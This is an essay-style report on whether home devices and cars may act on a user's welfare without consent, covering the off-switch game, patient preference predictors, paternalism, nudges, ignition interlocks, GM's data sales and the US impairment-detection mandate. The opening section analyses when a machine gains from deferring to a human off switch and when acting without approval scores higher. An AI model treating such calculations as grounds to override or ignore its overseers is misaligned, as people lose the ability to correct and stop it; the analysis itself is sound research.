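In their game, a robot aims to benefit a human but is unsure how much its proposed action would be worth to her. It can act at once without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *U* to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

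Suppose the action is a power cut, with a 0.7 chance of being worth 6 to the person and a 0.3 chance of being worth −4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3. If the stove waits, a person who judges correctly allows the cut when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The difference of 1.2 is exactly the harm that her veto prevents. In general:

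Gain from waiting = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0) }

The gain from leaving the switch alone equals the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good (here 4.2) or the expected harm from the cases where it is bad (here 1.2), whichever is smaller. It can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. Even a machine that is 99% sure the action is good does better by leaving the switch alone, though the gain shrinks as the machine becomes more certain.

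The proof assumes that the human judges well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to give a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. In the stove example, suppose the person gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time. (This is cruder than the paper's model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.) Waiting is then worth 4.2 − 5.4*e*, which drops below 3 once *e* passes about 0.22. Someone drunk, half asleep or confused could easily be wrong that often. This is a problem for welfare devices, because many of them are meant for moments when a person's judgement is failing.

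The machine's doubt also has to be real and in the right amount. If the machine is certain of *U*, waiting for the human gains nothing, and it loses value if the human makes mistakes. Adding artificial doubt is a poor fix, because too much uncertainty makes the machine hand back so many decisions that it is of little use, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

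The original game assumes that the human knows everything the machine does, which is rarely true of a person and a device full of sensors. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that, even with a perfectly rational human, the machine's best policy is sometimes to act without her approval. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete files on a person's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations of the two are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

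| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code it has. With the old system she should refuse, because the possible loss of 5 outweighs the possible gain of 3. With the new system she should agree, and the average result is 1. If the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. The most she can lose without having approved is 1, and when the assistant does ask, she knows that the code is new.

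Telling people more solves this problem if the machine can pass on everything it has observed, but partial information is less reliable. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the machine a limited way to communicate, or giving the human more information, can mean that the machine's best policy is to defer to her less often. A stove that wakes someone with "Cut power?" and two buttons has a very limited way to communicate.

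Both models also assume that getting the human's answer does not reduce the payoff, and Garber and colleagues note that earlier work by Freedman and Gleave found the original result to depend on this. In the stove example, asking brings no net gain if waking the person lowers the payoff by more than 1.2. If she is unconscious, she cannot use the switch at all.

The game therefore gives a good reason, based on expected outcomes, for a veto window when the person is awake, competent and well informed. For everyone else, the expected outcome can be better with or without one. For the off switch to work for them too, the designer has to make obeying it a fixed rule, because a device that recalculates the value of obeying each time may calculate that it shouldn't obey.

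### Can a prediction stand in for consent?

If a device can't ask a person what they want, it might predict what they would say. Doctors face a similar problem with patients who can't communicate. The usual standard is substituted judgement, in which a relative or other surrogate tries to decide as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. Surrogates get the factual question wrong in roughly a third of hypothetical cases.

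Software might predict a patient's wishes better. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the idea goes back to 2007, and Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed it in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about hypothetical treatments and then predicting a patient's wishes from traits such as age, education and religion. One criticism, which *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* repeats, is that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not the averages of people like them.

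In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed the P4, a design based on a language model trained further on text by or about the individual patient. No one had finished building it when *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the debate, but another team had tested a similar tool that used different methods. That tool's predictions were 70.6% accurate, about as good as those of typical surrogates or better.

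Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, objects that respecting people's autonomy means more than giving them the "right" treatment. Even an accurate prediction of what a person would want isn't a choice, because the person hasn't decided anything. Similarly, a friend who takes someone's car without asking doesn't have her permission, even if he correctly guessed that she would lend it to him.

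The reasons for requiring consent support the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists seven, including protection, trust, the prevention of abuse, and non-domination, which roughly means not living at the mercy of someone else's power. An accurate prediction could protect a person from unwanted treatment, but it doesn't prevent domination, because whoever runs the predictor still holds all the power, however kindly they use it.

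Annoni also argues that if a prediction can respect the autonomy of someone who is unconscious, it should be able to do the same for someone who is awake. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo, on the reasonable guess that the patient would approve. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that this doesn't follow, because a competent person's current choice has clear priority. When no choice is possible, doctors should look for an advance directive, and only then turn to the person's general values, which a predictor might help them infer. They add that strictly requiring explicit, first-person consent would also rule out emergency treatment of unconscious patients, which almost everyone accepts.

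The reply works for hospitals, but it does very little to justify household devices acting on predictions. Someone in the next room can still choose, so a device should ask her even if it predicts that she would want the power off. Prediction is therefore useful only when she can't be reached and has left no instructions. Even then, Earp and colleagues intend the P4 as one piece of evidence for the people making the decision, whereas a stove would be acting on the prediction alone. Taken at face value, 70.6% accuracy would justify an action under Horvitz's formula only if the harm from a mistake were less than about 2.4 times the benefit of a correct action. That might justify turning down a stove ring, but probably not sending strangers to break down a door.

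A better use for predictions is to draft permissions for the person to approve. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a P4 could fill in an advance directive while the patient is still well, for the patient to correct and approve. A stove could likewise propose an entry for the permission record based on how its owner cooks, and she would decide whether to approve it. The prediction would only save her some work at setup.

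One feature of the P4 would be risky to copy. Earp and colleagues want it to predict the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have decided otherwise, for example by refusing a drip out of a morbid fear of needles. An unconscious patient has no present refusal to override, but in a device used by people who are awake, the same aim would put the software's estimate of their real values ahead of what they say they want.

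## Protecting people from their own choices

The protective view allows a device to act for someone who has given no permission and, if the danger is serious enough, for someone who has said no. Philosophers call this *paternalism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will make them better off. Seat-belt laws are an example, and most drivers put up with them.

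### Mill's unsafe bridge

The classic case comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to walk onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says an official, or anyone else, may grab him and turn him back. This doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

Mill is an unlikely source of support for paternalists, because he held that when someone's conduct affects nobody else, society may advise, persuade or avoid them but may not force them. He thought grabbing a man about to cross an unsafe bridge fitted this rule, since it helps the man do what he already wants, which is to reach the other side alive.

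Mill would let a stranger pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there were no time to warn him. This is the closest classical example to a device that can't hold a conversation, because the rescuer can act but can't explain. Suppose a driver falls asleep at 110 km/h and her car drifts towards oncoming traffic. She doesn't want to crash, and no alarm would wake her in time to steer. A car that brakes and steers back into its lane does for her what Mill would let the stranger do.

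Mill's exception is narrow, though. When harm is possible but not certain, he says, only the person taking the risk can judge whether their reason is good enough, so other people should only warn them. A driver who has yawned four times is in danger but may well get home safely, so under Mill's rule the car should sound a chime and do nothing more. Mill does not apply this rule to children, delirious people, or anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

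Mill's demand for certainty is hard to apply to devices, because they work with probabilities. Taken strictly, it would rule out nearly every automatic intervention, since no sensor reading makes a fire certain. A looser interpretation would count a danger as certain once no sensible person would take the chance, but Mill doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, so a designer would still have to choose a threshold.

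A maker could also abuse the condition that there is no time for a warning. A stove may be unable to warn anyone only because its maker left out a speaker. Unlike Mill's rescuer, who had seconds to act, the maker had years to provide a way to warn people. Mill's bridge example therefore justifies an intervention only where a decent warning would have come too late, as when the oil is already alight, or couldn't have got through, as when the wearer of a watch is unconscious.

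In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the story, the man speaks only Japanese, so the bystander can't warn him. The bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, paternalists disagree about whether to let him.

A device could intervene with a pause that the person can end. For example, a stove could cut the power, show the pan's temperature, and come back on if the cook presses a button. Pressing it is some evidence that she is there and knows about the pan. Without the button, the stove would be stopping someone who may know what she is doing.

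### Soft and hard paternalism

A drunk cook can press the button too, so it matters how good the person's judgement is at that moment. The philosopher Joel Feinberg built his theory of paternalism around this question, as Arneson (2005) explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. *Soft paternalism* permits interference only when the choice isn't really voluntary, while *hard paternalism* also permits it when a competent adult has chosen freely and knows the facts.

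Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Threats, factual mistakes, bad reasoning, haste, and emotions that prevent clear thought all make a choice less voluntary. A choice must be more voluntary before others have to respect it when the possible harm is more severe or more permanent. By this standard, a stove could reasonably accept one tap from a sleepy cook who wants to keep a pan of soup warm, but require something more deliberate before reheating smoking oil.

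Feinberg was writing about which acts the criminal law may forbid, so applying his distinction to appliances stretches it. The distinction still separates cases that a device could easily treat alike.

Feinberg counts an extremely drunk person as temporarily incompetent, so a soft paternalist could take that person's car keys for their own sake. This doesn't cover everyone over the legal limit. A man with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.09%, just above the usual American limit of 0.08%, may know the risk and have decided while sober to drive home. If he could hurt only himself, a soft paternalist might have to let him drive.

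When a woman with dementia leaves home at 2 a.m., the relevant legal concept is *decision-making capacity*, the ability to make a particular decision at the time it arises. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have it. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up or communicate a decision. Neither an unwise decision nor a diagnosis proves incapacity. The woman may be able to decide to take a walk but not to sell her house, and she may be able to make the decision about the walk at noon but not at night.

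A door sensor can't run that test. It detects that the door has opened at an unusual hour, which also happens when someone takes out the rubbish. Under the Act, anyone who restrains a person lacking capacity must reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to them, and the restraint must be in proportion to how likely and how serious the harm is. Turning on a hallway light and playing a reminder that it is night would interfere very little, whereas locking the door would interfere a great deal and could be lethal in a fire. The case for a stronger response is better if it is freezing outside and she has got lost before, but it depends on somebody having already established facts about her that the sensor can't find out by itself.

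A healthy man who opens his fridge for a snack at midnight is awake, sober and aware of what he is eating. One snack does him almost no harm, so soft paternalism gives no reason for the fridge to lock. Predicting that he will regret the snack in the morning doesn't change this. Arneson discusses young people who choose to smoke even though they know that older smokers usually regret starting. On Feinberg's view, the later regret doesn't make the present choice any less voluntary, and a soft paternalist can't use it to justify a ban. The fridge could remind the man about his diet if he had asked it to, but it would then be acting on permission he gave in advance.

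Only hard paternalism could justify locking this man's fridge. Arneson thinks Feinberg's arguments against hard paternalism are the best available, but that they fail. He points out that some interferences badly damage a person's control over their life, while others hardly affect it. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important choice both override people's judgement about their own good, but the seat-belt law takes away very little of what they care about. When the loss of control is that slight and an enormous amount of the person's own good is at stake, Arneson calls an absolute refusal to interfere "fanaticism".

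This is hard to answer in principle. Arneson claims only that nobody has shown hard paternalism to be always wrong, which leaves open how often it is right. Somebody still has to judge whether the good is enormous and the loss slight for the person in question. That judgment is easy for seat belts, because buckling up takes three seconds and hardly anyone has a serious reason not to. Locking the fridge door meets neither condition, because it prevents almost no harm and is insulting.

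### Defaults and choice engines

Perhaps a device can protect people without forcing them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that people often decide badly by their own standards, and that whoever designs a choice can help by making the better option easier to take. They call such a design a *nudge* if it changes behaviour predictably without removing any option or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, more people save when employers enrol them in a pension automatically and let them leave easily. Thaler and Sunstein add that designers have to arrange choices in some way, since a form must have a default even if nobody has thought about it.

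The Apple Watch's fall detection, which is turned on automatically for older wearers, is a default of this kind. Most of these wearers, including those who never open the settings, presumably want help if they are lying injured on the floor.

Defaults work largely because people leave them unchanged, and those who think a device needs advance permission won't count that inertia as consent. Supporters of nudging can reply that a default is justified without consent if it helps most people and the rest can easily refuse it. That defence fails if people have to go through six menus to turn the default off.

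The Stanford Encyclopedia lists three objections to some nudges: people may not notice them, they may exploit faults in people's reasoning, and they may be manipulative. The first is the easiest to fix. In a study of end-of-life care that the encyclopedia cites, telling people that a default had been chosen for its effect on them didn't weaken that effect. A watch maker could explain on the first screen that fall detection is on, and why, probably without losing many users.

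In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2024) extended the idea to software by proposing "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers who lack information or make predictable mistakes. These engines mainly target "internalities", costs that people impose on their future selves, such as years of high fuel bills from a car that looked cheap. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* describes an engine that recommends a car to suit each buyer. If the buyer has no interest in an electric car, the engine can suggest a petrol model that uses relatively little fuel.

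Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that AI systems can help people overcome their biases while respecting their autonomy and dignity. Because people want different things, he insists on personalisation and a high degree of freedom of choice. He also concedes that poorly informed or self-interested actors could take over these systems, that the systems could deceive or manipulate people, and that the law needs to guard against these risks.

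The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. If the advice is nearly always good, people have little reason to check it, and they could stop using their freedom to choose otherwise even though they formally still have it. That worry is stronger for a device that acts in the background. Someone whose thermostat adjusts the bedroom for better sleep may never find out that there was a choice, whereas a car buyer knows they are choosing and can look at the alternatives.

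### Conly's defence of coercion

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) rejects nudging as a compromise, arguing that it still manipulates people and leaves those who most need help free to ignore it. If the aim is to help people get what they want in the long run, Conly argues, openly forbidding the worst choices is better. Conly would ban cigarettes, for instance, because most smokers also want to be healthy and live long, and smoking defeats those aims.

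Conly rejects the common objection that overriding an adult's decision disrespects them by treating them as less than a rational agent. She argues that psychologists have shown how badly everyone reasons about risk and the future, so it is no insult to treat people as poor reasoners. People already accept this when they let doctors control access to prescription drugs.

Conly supports a ban only if it meets four conditions. The activity must conflict with the person's long-term aims, the ban must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and there must be no more efficient way to get the same result. A fridge that locks at midnight won't stop someone from snacking if there are biscuits in the cupboard, so it fails the second condition. A stove that won't heat an empty pan enough to start a fire meets the conditions more easily, because almost nobody wants a fire and the limit takes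 little away from the cook.

The first reply to Conly is that planners make mistakes too. The engineers who write a stove's rules have the same biases as its owner and know much less about the owner's kitchen. Conly had legislation in mind, which people can debate before it passes and vote to repeal, whereas a software update can change the rules in a million kitchens overnight without any debate.

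Conly could answer that planners only need to choose better than people do when left alone, and that they can study thousands of cases without being tired or hungry. This is plainly true for some hazards. An engineer knows better than most cooks the temperature at which oil catches fire. It is much less plausible that planners know better than a tired nurse whether the nurse should drive home after a night shift or sleep in the car park.

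People's aims also differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes interfering with the means someone has chosen from interfering with their ends. Stopping a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float corrects a factual mistake, while stopping him if he jumps because he values spontaneity overrides his values. Conly wants to correct only mistakes about means, but devices can't easily distinguish those mistakes from choices that reflect a person's values. A motorcyclist without a helmet may have misjudged the risk, or she may understand it and prefer to feel the wind in her hair. An 85-year-old who salts his food may have forgotten his blood pressure, or he may have decided that enjoying dinner matters more to him.

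Even someone who cares only about results has reason to be cautious about interfering. According to the encyclopedia, a general rule of interfering isn't justified if nobody can tell when interference helps and when it harms. Much of the argument for protecting people this way therefore depends on whether the sensors can distinguish the two.

### Harm to other people

Stopping someone because their choice could hurt other people isn't paternalism. Under Mill's second maxim, people are answerable for conduct that damages the interests of others. Sunstein (2025) similarly suggests in *Brave New World* that a choice engine might "nudge or require" consumers to take account of the costs they impose on other people.

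Drunk driving does both kinds of harm. The figures below come from *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026) by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. They cover deaths in 2024 in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more.

| Who died | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired drivers | 7,247 | 61% |
| Passengers riding with them | 1,483 | 12% |
| People in other vehicles | 1,858 | 16% |
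| Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles | 1,316 | 11% |
| **Total** | **11,904** | **100%** |

If every car could stop a drunk driver, most of the lives saved might be those of the drunk drivers. But the main justification for stopping them by force is the other 39% of deaths, 4,657 people in a year, because a driver's right to risk his own life does not extend to theirs. The risk to others also justifies stopping the man with a blood alcohol level of 0.09% who knows what he is doing, a case that soft paternalism left open.

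The share falls to 27% if all passengers are excluded. An adult who gets into a car knowing that the driver is drunk has arguably accepted some of the risk, but some passengers don't know, and others have no say. Of the children who died in these crashes, 117 were riding with an impaired driver.

The case for a car that stops a drunk person from driving rests largely on the danger to other people. Walking home drunk is dangerous for the walker, but nobody proposes shoes that lock when the wearer has had too much to drink. If cars could injure only their drivers, then, as with the shoes, only a hard paternalist could defend a car that blocked a competent adult from driving.

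The success of a safety system in cars is therefore weak support for giving home appliances similar powers. Preventing harm to others is a reason to give such powers to a stove in a block of flats, where a fire can spread to the neighbours. That reason is weaker for a stove in a detached house whose owner lives alone, and it hardly applies to a fridge.

Mill adds that harm to others can justify interference but doesn't always. A car that strands a sober woman fleeing a violent partner also harms someone, and a fair assessment would count that harm.

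### Ignition interlocks for convicted drivers

Courts and licensing authorities already require some drivers to use an *alcohol ignition interlock*, which keeps them from driving drunk. It is a breath tester about the size of a smartphone, wired into a car's ignition. The driver blows into it, and the car won't start if the reading is above a set limit. According to the *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026) from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, most American states set the limit at 0.02%, well below the ordinary legal limit, and drivers typically keep the device for at least six months.

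Makers of ignition interlocks have had to plan for cheating. Some interlocks require the driver to hum while blowing and others take a photograph, so that a sober friend can't start the car, according to Hedin, Raphael and Shem-Tov's study of California's law, *An Evaluation of an Expansion of the Use of Ignition Interlock Devices* (2024). The device also requires further samples on the road and logs every result. Blueprints' review of the evidence on one state's programme, *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, reports that these retests usually come every 10 to 15 minutes and that the driver gets several minutes to pull over somewhere safe.

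Interlocks clearly reduce drunk driving while they are in the car. Hedin and colleagues review a randomised trial of nearly 1,400 repeat offenders in Maryland, in which 2.4% of those assigned to an interlock committed another drink-driving offence within the year, against 6.7% of the control group. That is a 64% reduction, even though some people assigned to an interlock never installed one. Two meta-analyses cited in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* pooled the results of many studies and also found a reduction of about 64%.

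The benefit mostly disappears once the device comes out. In the second year of the Maryland trial, when most of the interlocks were gone, the two groups reoffended at rates too close to tell apart. A later Maryland trial is the exception. Researchers randomly assigned 1,927 drivers to a two-year interlock restriction or to the usual penalties. *Effects of Administrative Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers* (2011) reports that the interlock group's risk of reoffending was 36% lower during the restriction and 26% lower in the two years after it.

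Treatment may help the interlock's effect last. Florida requires treatment for alcohol problems when the interlock repeatedly locks a driver out. *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* (2016) compared 640 repeat offenders who received this treatment with 806 similar offenders who weren't required to get it, and found 32% less reoffending in the treated group after the devices were removed. The study wasn't randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests the log of blocked starts is useful for deciding who needs help.

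Some states remove the ignition interlock only after the driver has had a period without violations. The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving* reports reoffending rates of 1.7% and 3.7% in two states with such laws, compared with 5.6% and 6% in two states without them. Four states are too few to rule out other explanations, and Smith (2023), the report behind the comparison, received funding from an interlock company.

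California's experience shows the importance of getting the device into cars. Among people arrested for drink-driving there in 2019, about 2% of those who fitted an interlock were arrested for it again within two years, against 10% of those who didn't. Much of that gap probably reflects differences between the people who fit one and those who don't. To get round this, Hedin and colleagues used a change in the law that raised installation rates in 54 counties while rates fell in the other four. They estimate that fitting an interlock reduced repeat arrests by 16.9% and crashes by 25.9%. The two-year window could include months when the device wasn't in the car, which may partly explain why the reduction in arrests is so far below 64%.

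Only about 15% of California's drink-driving arrests led to an interlock, so repeat arrests across the state fell by 2.5%. The effect on crashes is also less certain than the 25.9% suggests. Earlier evaluations in California found that people who fitted interlocks had more crashes overall, possibly because they could drive legally when their licences would otherwise have been suspended.

MADD counts blocked starts using data from the major interlock companies. Between December 2006 and the end of 2025, interlocks stopped 5,695,274 attempts to start a car with a breath reading of 0.08% or more, including 336,883 in 2025. At the stricter limit of 0.02%, interlocks blocked 2,656,155 attempts in 2025, about 87% of them below the 0.08% legal limit for most drivers. MADD is counting attempts rather than people or crashes, so a driver who blows three times in an evening may count three times, and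 some drivers would have changed their minds anyway.

An alcohol interlock is easier to justify than most devices that overrule their users. Even Mill would have allowed a special legal restriction on a person already convicted of violence while drunk, because their drinking had become a danger to others. An interlock order likewise follows from something the driver did. It lasts for a set time, and the driver knows exactly what the device measures.

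However, NHTSA found that only 6% of the impaired drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 had a drink-driving conviction from the previous five years. Congress has told the regulator to require technology in all new cars that passively detects impairment (NHTSA, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, 2026). Such a system would test millions of people who have never driven drunk. Because those drivers have done nothing to justify the test, its defenders have to show that the danger to others is great enough to justify testing everyone.

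## The case for devices that leave welfare alone

Under the fourth position, a fridge should keep food cold and a stove should heat pans, and neither should monitor the people who use it. A maker may add parts that keep the machine itself safe, such as a fuse that melts when a motor overheats, but not software that infers how a person is doing and then acts for their good. The arguments for this position would apply even to a fridge that judged its owner's condition perfectly.

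### Steering that adapts to each person

An ordinary nudge is easy to inspect. A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake does so for every customer, and anyone can see the arrangement. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) argues that software has produced a much stronger kind of nudge.

Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything, but the hump is the same for everyone, so it slows an ambulance as much as a speeding teenager, while Google Maps works out a new route whenever the driver ignores a turn. Yeung calls this adaptive steering *hypernudging*, in which software keeps rearranging a person's options in response to new data about them and everyone else.

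Suppose a fridge aims to reduce late-night snacking. The feedback Yeung describes would run in three directions:

- **To the person.** The fridge detects that a man takes cheese at 11 p.m. after short nights, so it shows him a picture of yoghurt at 10:45. If he ignores it, the fridge tries something else tomorrow.
- **To the designer.** The maker receives a record of what worked, which it can store and reuse for another purpose.
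- **From the population.** If soup works better than yoghurt on similar men in 40,000 other kitchens, he gets soup.

The man can still eat the cheese, so by Thaler and Sunstein's definition the fridge has only nudged him. But he is unlikely to notice the nudge, and comparing his fridge with his neighbour's wouldn't reveal much because the two display different things. If he refuses, his refusal becomes more data for the next attempt. The maker can also keep secret the model that picks the pictures. A single software change can affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

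Yeung doubts that the man could consent to all this, and cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year. A notice detailed enough to be informative would overwhelm people, and a short one would leave out what they need to know. Companies also collect data for uses they haven't thought of yet, so they can't describe those uses in advance. Yeung argues that even valid consent to data processing isn't consent to manipulation. Consent to manipulation would need a separate and franker notice, like a sign at the cafeteria door explaining why the fruit is at the front.

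Yeung expects such a sign to weaken the nudge, quoting the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that these techniques "work best in the dark". But in the study of end-of-life care cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia, telling people about a default didn't weaken its effect. Disclosure may therefore weaken a nudge less than Yeung expects, at least for one fixed default. The finding may not apply to a prompt that changes every night.

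Yeung's paper is a theoretical argument, mostly about Google and Facebook, and doesn't measure how far hypernudges change behaviour. A fridge has much less influence than a phone, because people look at it for only a few seconds at a time. Yeung also sets aside systems that make the decision themselves, as a stove does when it cuts its own power, and treats them as separate and more coercive. Her argument therefore applies to suggestions and reminders, which look like the mildest things a device can do, but has little bearing on power cuts or ambulance calls.

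### Power that the maker never uses

Suppose the fridge does none of this, but its maker could make it start tonight with a software update. Republican political philosophers (named after the Roman republic, not the American party) would say that the owner has already lost some freedom, though many people would say the owner has lost nothing so far. In the philosophers' standard example, a kindly master never interferes with his slave, but the slave is still unfree because he can do as he likes only as long as the master allows it.

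The best-known modern version of the idea is in Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), which defines freedom as *non-domination*. In his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can do it at will, with nothing forcing it to consider the other person's interests as that person sees them.

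A connected stove fits the definition fairly well. Its owner decides what to cook and when, but its maker can change overnight what the stove will allow, and the terms of service may let the maker do so without asking her. The stove still fits the definition if the maker has a good record, because the kindly master had a good record too.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival view of freedom, reply that a person's freedom depends on how probable the interference is. A company that would lose its customers by locking their stoves is very unlikely to do it, so on their view the owner is almost as free as she was with her old stove. Pettit answers that this view must be wrong, because it implies that a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master into leaving him alone.

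That is a good answer about slaves, but a stove owner can complain, sue or buy another stove, so courts and competitors already limit part of the maker's power. The argument is stronger when switching is hard, as it is for a tenant whose landlord chose the stove or a patient whose insurer pays for the watch.

The republican argument opposes unchecked remote control, so it also doesn't favour a basic stove over one that protects its user. A heat cut-off built into the hardware protects the cook without giving anybody power over her, while a stove with no welfare functions gives its maker a lot of power if it accepts any update. One remedy is to require the owner's approval for any update that adds a new kind of sensing or action, as the expiry line in Maria's permission record does. Blocking all updates would be worse, because connected devices need security repairs.

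### Insurers, advertisers and the maker's own interests

A company that can change a device's behaviour may have its own reasons for doing so. An insurer would like to use a drowsiness monitor's readings to set prices. An electricity company that pays to control a thermostat wants the home to use less power on the hottest afternoons, when the person there most wants to be cool.

The best-documented case is General Motors (GM). Its OnStar service connects cars to the company, and a feature called Smart Driver recorded how people drove. GM said it created the feature to promote safer driving, so it had a mild welfare function. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, accused GM of collecting and selling precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without adequate notice or consent.

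The FTC alleged that GM signed people up through a misleading process and sold their driving data to consumer reporting agencies, among others. These agencies compiled reports that insurers used to set rates and refuse cover. The data included every instance of hard braking, late-night driving and speeding, according to *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*, a summary of the complaint by the law firm Hunton.

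GM dropped Smart Driver less than two months after the *New York Times* exposed its sales of driver data, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026). GM said it was responding to customer feedback. The FTC's order, made final in January 2026, bars GM from giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency responders. GM must also let customers get a copy of their data and request its deletion.

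GM says it now asks car buyers for consent at the dealership, according to TechCrunch's *The FTC's data-sharing order against GM is finally settled*. A buyer working through a stack of finance papers is not much better placed to consider that request than the ICO's smartwatch owner at step 12 of 20.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations, which were about the sale of data and not about how the cars intervened. It still matters for welfare devices, because a driver who suspects that a record of tired driving will raise her premium has a reason to switch the monitor off. People who often drive tired have the most reason to do this, and they may also be the ones who most need the warning.

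A manufacturer can change its plans for a device after selling it, as Samsung did with its fridges. In April 2025 a Samsung executive told The Verge, a technology news site, that the company had no plans for advertisements on its appliance screens. That September, Samsung confirmed that it was testing promotions and advertisements on some Family Hub fridges in the United States. A software update added them to fridges that people had already bought. Samsung said the programme was meant to add value for customers and that the advertisements didn't rely on personal data. Owners can turn them off in the settings.

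An advertisement on a kitchen screen is a small annoyance in itself, but the same screen shows what food is running low and suggests what to cook. If a snack company will pay for space there, the maker earns less from a fridge that steers people away from snacks. Samsung's account of the advertisements gives no reason to think they influence the suggestions, but the owner cannot check whether the fridge suggests a recipe because it is good for her.

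### The dispute over impairment detection in American cars

Distrust of this kind has shaped the American argument over cars that detect drunk drivers. Congress passed the HALT Drunk Driving Act in 2021 as part of an infrastructure law, directing NHTSA to require that new cars passively detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Opponents call the required technology a "kill switch".

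The US "kill switch" mandate doesn't give the government power to disable vehicles remotely, although that is the most widespread claim about it. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile 'Kill Switch' Mandate* (2026) describes such a switch. MADD, which campaigned for the law, points out that it doesn't authorise remote shutdown, location tracking or police access to driving data. MADD isn't neutral, but the Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn't ready*, which opposes the mandate, agrees that nobody is designing the technology to work that way. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, also rejects the popular claim that 2027 models will have government shut-off switches.

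However, a car that meets the requirement could refuse to start based on its own measurements of the driver, so people who object to that have understood the law correctly. MADD's assurance about data is also weaker than it sounds, because a law that doesn't authorise the sale of driving data doesn't forbid it either. GM sold its customers' braking records without a law authorising it. MADD says it would work with any member of Congress on privacy protections, which would address the concern better than its assurance does.

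Opponents in Congress have tried several ways to stop the mandate. The No Kill Switches in Cars Act, introduced in February 2025, would repeal it. On 22 January 2026 the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment from Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to bar spending on the mandate, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House* reports that Republicans backed the amendment by 160 to 57.

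Two more Republicans then tried to attach a repeal to other bills. Chip Roy of Texas proposed adding one in April to a bill that, according to the Dallas Observer, would renew a foreign-intelligence surveillance law. Eric Burlison (2026) of Missouri drafted another in May.

The opponents did better in the House Appropriations Committee, which in June adopted an amendment that denies money for writing the rule and instead says the Transportation Secretary "may study" the technology. The committee then approved the whole spending bill by 34 votes to 27 (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). A committee vote doesn't change the law, and in July Representative Scott Perry was still promoting the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, citing privacy and cost (McGreevy, *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'*, 2026).

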